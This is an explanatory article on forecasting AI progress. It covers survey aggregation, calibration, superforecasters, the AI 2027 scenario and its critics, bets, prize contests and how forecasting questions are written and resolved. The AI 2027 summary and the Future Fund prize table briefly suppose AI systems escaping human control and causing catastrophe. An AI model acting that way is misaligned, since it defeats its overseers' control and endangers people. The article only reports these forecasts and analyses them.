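# Forecast aggregation and competitive forecasting on AI progress

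## What a forecasting exercise on AI progress is

In a forecasting exercise on AI progress, organisers write questions about what artificial intelligence will do by a given date, and people or programs answer with forecasts. A forecast is a probability for an event, or a probability distribution for a quantity, stated before anyone knows the outcome. When the date arrives, someone decides what happened and works out how accurate each participant's forecasts were.

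Forecasters use numbers because words like "likely" mean different things to different readers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the plan's chances at roughly 30%, and told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently thought the phrase meant something better.

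### One question from start to finish

In late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, and researchers from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, opened a survey to collect forecasts about AI in 2025. One question was "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" A benchmark such as FrontierMath is a set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, so a model's performance can be given as a single figure. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that FrontierMath contains hundreds of original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians typically need hours or days to solve each one, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Benchmarks suit forecasting because developers often publish scores with a new model, and forecasters can try to extend the trend in past scores.

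Most of the wording of a forecasting question is its resolution criteria, the rules that organisers write in advance. These name the source of the answer and settle details such as whether a system may submit a hundred answers to each problem and keep the best, and how much it may spend on computing. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gives the rules for the 2026 edition, which moved to a harder part of the benchmark. They forbid picking the best of several automatically marked answers, and they cap the cost at what people would earn for the same work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say.

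Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, of whom 353 answered the FrontierMath question. Each gave a central estimate and could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the true value.

The organisers next computed an aggregate, a single forecast that represents all the respondents' forecasts. They took the median of the respondents' medians, as described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. For FrontierMath, the aggregate was 40%. The resolution, the official decision on the answer, came after the year ended. It was 40.7%, based on tests by Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark. Lifland was responsible for the resolutions and the scoring method, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

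The last stage is scoring, which gives each person a number for how well their forecasts matched the outcomes. A score on one question is almost no evidence of skill, since a careless guess of 41 would have scored very well here. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* therefore advises readers to look only at scores over many questions.

### Events, quantities and the median

The FrontierMath question concerns a quantity. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also ran a version about an event, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters. An event either happens or does not, so a forecast of one needs only a single probability.

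To forecast a quantity, the forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the possible values, which on Metaculus means dragging and stretching one or more bell curves. Readers usually look at three points of the distribution: the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. The site also hosted a copy of the survey question, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). When 15 people had answered, their combined distribution had a lower quartile of 52, a median of 65.7 and an upper quartile of 78.5. The group thus gave a 25% chance to a score below 52, even odds to a score above or below 65.7, and a 25% chance to a score above 78.5, so they gave less than 25% to a score above 85. A distribution therefore contains an answer to the event question, and to any other event question about the same number. Questions that begin with "when" work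 in the same way, with a date as the quantity.

The word "median" has two meanings here. In one person's distribution, it is the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. In a group, it is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. Suppose five people expect scores of 20, 30, 40, 45 and 90. The median is 40 and the average is 45. If the highest forecast rises from 90 to 100, the average rises to 47 and the median stays at 40. Organisers like the median because a few extreme answers can't move it far, though this is a drawback when an extreme answer is correct.

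### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance and about fourteen happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only ten happen, the forecaster was overconfident. For quantities, calibration is tested with ranges. If forecasters are 80% sure of each range they give, about four in five of those ranges should contain the true value.

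Luck makes calibration hard to judge from a few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of twenty independent events, the expected number that happen is fourteen, but the actual number will typically be about two away from that. A forecaster whose "70%" events really happen 60% of the time would average twelve, so the two are hard to tell apart. With 200 questions, the expected counts are 140 and 120, and luck typically moves them by only six or seven, so the difference is visible.

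Besides being well calibrated, a useful forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not. If half of the events in a contest happen, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not help anyone tell which events are more likely.

### The IARPA tournament and the superforecasters

The practice grew out of political psychology. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about quite fundamental matters, and began collecting predictions that he could later check against events. In the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical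 models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts in that study took part anonymously, with no public winners or losers, and had no special reason to do their best.

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting contest among five university teams. The teams recruited forecasters, asked them geopolitical questions (such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012) and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions.

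The project also ran experiments within the contest, randomly assigning participants to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that both training and teamwork improved accuracy, even though the training took only about 45 minutes. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as it should have if their earlier success had been luck. That year, their average error score in the first week of a question was 0.25, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

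It is harder to say how much of that gap came from talent, because the chosen 60 also gained gifted teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues left testing the title's effect to later experiments.

The word "superforecaster" now has a slightly wider meaning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) applies it to people who reached the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament, and to others who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament, where they forecast geopolitics, so their skill at forecasting AI needs to be tested separately.

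AI questions came later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and the same questions ran in parallel on Hypermind, another crowd forecasting platform. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, which he reviews in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022). The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a collection of contest problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. By 2023 several groups had forecast the same two, so *AI Forecasting Two Years In* could compare Hypermind's forecasters with Metaculus, AI experts and superforecasters.

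### Formats and organisers

The oldest format is the bet, in which two people who disagree settle on a claim, a date and a stake, and the loser gives up the stake. The stake doesn't have to be money. Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets", in which rival schools of thought promise beforehand to adjust their confidence according to the result.

Anyone can answer an open survey, usually once and within a few weeks. AI Digest's yearly survey is the main example on AI. Its organisers recruit largely through their own newsletter and social media, so it reaches people who already follow the subject.

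The organisers of a panel choose its members. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes monthly surveys of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Choosing the members lets the institute compare these groups, but Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters takes several weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

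In a tournament, participants forecast the same list of questions over a season and compete for rank or prizes. Metaculus divides each prize pool according to how accurate participants were and how much they forecast. Some of its tournaments admit programs as well as people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) follows one of these, the Metaculus Cup.

On a continuous platform, which has no seasons, users answer whichever questions interest them and revise their answers until each question closes. Metaculus, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin, shows a Community Prediction on each question, an aggregate that gives recent forecasts more weight. The company Good Judgment runs a similar platform, Good Judgment Open. In February 2026 it opened *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question about Humanity's Last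 Exam, which is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions.

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated outcome occurs. If a share that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency. Manifold splits its FrontierMath question into score ranges, each with its own price.

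The newest format is a contest for forecasting bots, programs that submit forecasts without human help and usually run on a language model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the fifth tournament in one such series, held from 7 January to 15 April 2026 to compare the bots with the best human forecasters and with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs an ongoing comparison, ForecastBench.

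### Why AI is a hard case

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though some experts deny that there is anything to explain. Forecasting AI is difficult partly because the evidence can change while a survey is open. During the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered in January therefore had very different evidence from those who answered in early December. The evidence also changed during LEAP's spring 2026 survey, in which members estimated how long a software task AI models could complete, on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that METR added a new model on 8 May, before the survey had ended.

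Benchmarks also become outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI is progressing faster than the tests meant to measure it. Once models solve nearly every task, scores can barely rise, and organisers must find a harder test with a shorter history to extrapolate from. Some benchmarks change while a question is still open. In July 2025 the maintainers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, altered most of its tasks, which made earlier and later scores hard to compare. Measures can also be discontinued. The 2025 survey asked about OpenAI's official rating of how persuasive its models were, but in April OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its rating framework, so the question never resolved.

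The third difficulty is that forecasters can share the same errors. Combining many forecasts works because individual mistakes tend to cancel, but Metaculus adds that this requires the group as a whole not to lean in one direction. If 100 people each typically miss by 20 points, in unrelated directions, their average will typically miss by about 2. But if they have all read the same commentary and start 10 points too low, their average will stay about 10 points too low, and adding ten thousand more readers of that commentary would not correct it. AI forecasters do tend to resemble one another. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most had some experience in the field.

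Errors are correlated across questions as well as across people. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within the same few months, and a forecaster who did not expect it will be wrong about all three. The calibration example above treated 200 questions as independent tests, but 200 questions about AI in a single year may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

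## Publishing a forecast that others can contest

Forecasters who share an error will not find it by averaging their answers, but an outsider may find it if the forecast is published and specific enough to dispute. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how much work a vague forecast leaves to its critics. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. To dispute this properly, Redwood's reviewer first had to restate the prediction in testable terms, then work out what should happen in the meantime if it were likely to come true.

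Authors can make their own forecasts easier to contest by dating their claims, attaching probabilities, inviting rival accounts, staking money and naming the people who will decide who was right. Eli Lifland notes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague account is more likely to be true than a detailed one. But a detailed account gives readers particular hypotheses to examine, even if each is improbable.

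### AI 2027

Lifland was talking about *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo, Alexander and two others. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. During 2027 the systems go from writing all of the company's code to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of the best humans. Each generation speeds up work on the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and humans lose control, and one in which the developers slow down.

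The authors wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, asked readers to "debate and counter" the scenario, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Many of their predictions have a date and a number, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company in 2026.

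### Written critiques

The month-by-month layout of *AI 2027* let critics mark exactly where they disagreed. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, went through the scenario section by section. Harms wrote "Full agreement" under mid-2025 and late 2026, but objected to the scenario having one company three or more months ahead of its rivals, because researchers change employers and talk to one another. Harms also doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" to AI in mid-2026, since societies usually change their views gradually.

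Harms did well on both points. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. In August 2026, AI Futures Project also conceded that China's awakening did not seem to have happened.

Other critics examined the calculations behind the dates. One of the authors' models extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and gave a lot of weight to a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings is 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, which never exceeds 50 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite within 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. A reader, Peter Johnson, complained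 that on this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would become artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, within a few years. The authors replied in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that their "quick-and-dirty" implementation of the trend did not suit arbitrary starting points. They still thought an accelerating trend was a real possibility, and said that a second model, less sensitive to this problem, had influenced them more.

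In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a longer critique of both models, arguing that the accelerating curve had little support in theory or data and that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model. The authors later acknowledged an error in the graph, and in December 2025 they released a new model. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, whose median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

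The AI Futures Project expected an intelligence explosion in which AI would accelerate AI research about 250-fold. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, questioned that speed using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if some share of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can speed up by at most one divided by that share. If 5% of AI research stayed at human speed, the limit would be 20-fold, and a 250-fold gain would require that share to be no more than 0.4%. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task has to stay at human speed. Experiments would still need computing power, however, and Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of it could matter a great deal. The argument then narrowed to how much more a brilliant researcher could learn from the same amount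 of computing.

### Rival accounts

Some people who disagree with a forecast publish their own. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. It became the usual counterpart to AI 2027, although they did not write it as a reply. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology.

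Testing the two accounts against each other is harder than it looks. Newman wrote on Second Thoughts that the accounts' predictions do not differ until "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this meant no evidence before then could favour either side, and Newman softened the claim to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier but worries that it will be too ambiguous to change many minds. If Newman is roughly right, a correct prediction about 2025 or 2026 does little to settle this dispute, because both sides could have made it.

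The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios instead of one in *The future of AI*. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it, and each has two endings and a list of assumptions. CFG dates the project from August 2024 to April 2025, so its staff did most of the work before AI 2027 came out. CFG meant the scenarios for testing policies against a range of futures and did not present them as ranked predictions. In "Plateau", AI runs short of training data and progress flattens by late 2026. If this doesn't happen, critics can't hold CFG to account, because it didn't say how likely each of the five scenarios was.

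Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, objected that debate about AI centres on a few high-profile scenarios, many with short timelines to AGI. It published detailed descriptions of two others, one with powerful AI tools that have limited ability to act on their own, and one with decentralised development that emphasises defensive technology. The institute also worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. Judges can award such a prize without waiting to see whether the milestones are reached, but it therefore does not reward accuracy.

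Metaculus also opened a question series on AI 2027, with advice from the scenario's authors. The questions cover AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight, and the site invited users to suggest more. The series is useful to readers because it gives separate probabilities for events that the scenario presents as a sequence, so someone who finds the first half plausible and the second half absurd can record both judgments.

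### What a bet reveals

Critics lose little if their arguments turn out to be wrong. A bet adds a penalty, and its terms give some information about what each side believes. A few weeks after publishing its forecast, the AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets with sceptics.

The first was with Jan Kulveit, who bet that AI 2027 would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in August 2021. The comparison was demanding because Kokotajlo had predicted AI chip export controls and $100 million training runs in the earlier scenario, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kulveit pays $800 if the judges find that AI 2027 has been as accurate as the earlier scenario as of April 2028, and receives $100 otherwise.

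Let p be the probability that AI 2027 passes this test. Kulveit's expected gain in dollars is 100(1 − p) − 800p, which simplifies to 100 − 900p. This is zero when p is 1/9, or about 11%. On average, Kulveit gains $55 if p is 5% and loses $80 if p is 20%. Assuming both sides want to make money, Kulveit thinks p is below 11% and the other side thinks it is above. The terms do not show how far above, since someone who believed 12% and someone who believed 90% would both accept them.

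The bet also exposed a disagreement inside the team. The colleague who announced it thought Kokotajlo's terms were "basically giving money away to Jan", which makes sense only if p is well below 1/9. Similarly, Lifland's own forecast favoured Diego Basch in the second bet. Basch staked $100 against $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, so the break-even probability was 50%. Lifland's median was 2030, which means he gave the milestone less than a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

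The odds of a small bet are an imperfect guide to belief, because the publicity alone may be worth $100. Winnings from a bet on transformative AI may also be worth less to the person who predicted it if AI upends the economy. Suppose the AI Futures Project valued its $800 winnings at only $400 if AI 2027 came true. It would then break even at a probability p where 400p = 100(1 − p), which makes p 1/5 instead of 1/9.

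A bet also needs someone to decide who won. Guillermo Rauch will judge Basch's bet. Kulveit's depends on a judgement of overall accuracy, and the parties agreed on a pool of judges: the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time. Even with a date, a sum and a judge, a bet still needs clear definitions. After a forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 appeared on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader offered to bet against it, but first wanted to settle what "knowledge work" meant and whether jobs that did not yet exist would count.

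The project received many more offers, but most depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. An explosion would probably decide a bet about unemployment and a bet about robot factories in the same direction. Ten such bets are close to one bet with ten times the stake, and observers learn little from the last nine. The project therefore asked for conditional bets, such as "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, X will happen". If there is no explosion in those years, nobody pays. These bets would separate disagreements about the consequences of an explosion from disagreements about its date.

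### Why a scenario is hard to score

A scenario is one path through many possible events, and nobody expects all of it to come true. If a scenario contains twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all twenty are right is about 12%. Even an excellent forecaster who writes such a scenario will usually get something wrong.

The date in the title also caused confusion. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (the mode), but their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how this can happen. It gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. Its mode is 2027, but its median is the end of 2029, and it gives a 75% chance that the event comes after 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028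 while they were writing, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Many readers evidently missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings".

Delays explain part of the gap between the mode and the median. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one delay is likely. Harms compared this with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because people imagine every step going normally. Harms predicted that people would later say AI 2027 was too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

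### How the authors graded themselves

The authors addressed this by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in their scenario. They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress in 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

The individual results varied widely. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a company at that level in June.

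The overall result also depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power. If all fifteen count equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors averaged within categories first, so that computing would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. They were grading their own predictions and so had a motive to be lenient, but they chose the less flattering method.

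They then used the pace to correct the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the same period falls about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

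In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and the August estimate was 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the August calculation dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the failed SWE-bench one. The authors said their biggest error was their forecast of public concern about AI. They had measured concern with a Gallup poll in which Americans name the country's most important problem, and the share naming AI had not grown as they expected. They wondered whether a different measure would have been better, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A different measure might be better, but a forecaster who changes the measure after seeing the result can explain away almost any miss.

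Outsiders reached different verdicts depending on what they measured. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, judged that reality was about one month behind the scenario. That is milder than the authors' own grade, though a one-month delay over the first five months is a pace of about 83%. Ramez Naam was far harsher in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared the scenario's curve for the length of task that AI can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those the companies reported. The authors had found task length on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but they used METR's benchmark tasks, and Naam argues that real research is messier than the benchmark.

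### How the forecast changed

The authors have published new dates several times, lengthening their timelines during 2025 and then shortening them again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

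The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

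Critics could answer this forecast quickly because it had a date and a probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz, a possible judge of Kulveit's bet, has therefore taken a public position on a closely related question. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to a particular step, arguing that METR's measurement of how much AI helps with AI research does not show whether an excellent AI researcher would soon match experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

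The updates are hard to compare with the original for two reasons. The main milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to a superhuman researcher. Since August, the authors have also forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. They find this more informative than guessing how governments will act, but if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, nobody will be able to check the dates directly.

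### Paying people to change your mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used a contest to attract criticism of its AI forecasts. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, published probabilities for three claims about AI and offered prizes for analysis that changed them. In the contest, AGI meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree.

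| Claim | Published probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund also promised at least six smaller awards of $15,000 to $50,000, though it might give fewer if anyone won the larger prizes. It offered $200,000 each for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions and for a standard critique, so that people who agreed with the fund could win a prize.

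Unlike a bet, this kind of prize can be awarded before the outcome is known, so a contestant could have won money in a few months for an argument about 2100. The disadvantage is that the winner has to persuade the judge, and the fund was judging its own opinions. Beckstead acknowledged that contestants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment was therefore to review some entries and could recommend prizes the fund had failed to give. Beckstead called them a "lay jury" because their record of accuracy came from shorter-term questions.

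The contest was never properly tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the 23 December deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes and almost the same questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Its judges looked for essays that informed their thinking, so entrants did not need to push a probability past a threshold. That September, they gave six awards, including two first prizes. One first prize went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is not evidence for a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Without the thresholds, the prizes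 were easier to win, but it was harder for outsiders to tell whether the essays had changed anyone's mind.

### Vividness and anchoring

One objection to publishing forecasts like AI 2027 is that the most vivid forecast gets the attention, whether or not it is the most probable. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with two groups of professional forecasters. They asked the first group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the second for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but the second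 group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group.

The other objection concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25, and when it stopped at 65, the median answer was 45. If an irrelevant number can shift answers this much, a respected forecaster's number could shift them more. But moving towards that number may be reasonable, because the forecaster may know something.

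The evidence about AI forecasters themselves is mostly anecdotal. In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update*, one reader said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and withdrew the description. The reader was close to Lifland on two milestones, and remarked that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". The AI Futures Project's August update describes something similar among its forecasters. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that one measure of AI's help with coding was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower. The forecasters also admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo drew some confidence from three methods giving similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than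 it appears if the same people chose the inputs for all three.

It is unclear whether AI 2027 pulled other forecasters towards early dates. If so, it did not pull most of them too far, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the following year and a half were too slow. An organiser could measure the effect by showing a published forecast to a random half of the respondents before they answer. A simpler precaution is to have respondents write down their own numbers before seeing everyone else's.

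## Writing questions about AI and settling them

Writing down your own forecast first is useful only if people can later agree on the right answer, and loose wording often prevents that. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a film made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. The AI short *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC declined to screen it after a backlash. The reviewers could not establish that general audiences had liked it, so they graded the prediction "partial". The report also predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. The reviewers graded this correct because Kimi K3 had come first on a leaderboard for web development, but a reader who expected an overall lead would have marked it wrong.

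### What a question needs

A question writer has to choose an indicator relevant to the real concern, specify the source and the date, state the current value, define the edge cases, say what happens if the source disappears, and name who decides the outcome.

AI Digest's 2025 question about public concern was meant to measure whether Americans would come to see AI as a serious problem. The organisers used Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem as the indicator. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* reproduces the rules. The answer would be the average of the four most recent polls on 31 December 2025, counting replies that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology". Averaging helps because the percentages are so small. The organisers told respondents that recent readings were around or below 0.5%, which is about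 five people or fewer in a poll of 1,000.

The rules also covered the possibility that Gallup might add a separate category for AI. The answer would then be the sum of the two shares, or the larger share if the same people might be in both. If 1% named computers and 2% named AI, the answer would be 3% or 2%. AI Digest had the final say. The rules did not cover the possibility that Gallup would stop asking. Manifold's 2026 question *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which uses a different poll, resolves as ambiguous if the pollster YouGov runs no comparable poll in the last six months of the year.

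Careful rules do not help much if the indicator is poor. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Gallup measure is awkward. Cotra would rather track AI's median rank among all issues, but knows of no regular poll that measures it. People can dislike AI without thinking it is the country's biggest problem. In another Gallup survey, 47% of adults under 30 said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

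Organisers often choose a less relevant measure because it is a number they can look up. AI Digest, for example, measured the economic value of AI by adding up the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It left out Google and Microsoft because it is hard to tell how much of their revenue comes from AI. The answer also has to come soon enough to be useful. Questions that nobody can check for decades need the methods described later for expert panels.

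### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The 2025 survey had eleven questions, all optional. Five were about benchmarks related to AI research, because the organisers wanted to track the idea behind AI 2027, that automating this research would make AI improve much faster. Four were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The other two were about revenue and public concern.

The survey ran for seven weeks from the end of November 2024, and 421 respondents remained after the organisers filtered the data. Binksmith and colleagues note that some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, so the respondents may include those researchers' followers as well as the readers AI Digest recruited.

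The respondents were far from representative of the public, or even of AI experts. Epoch AI reports that four-fifths of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

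RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The figures in brackets in the table are for OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open.

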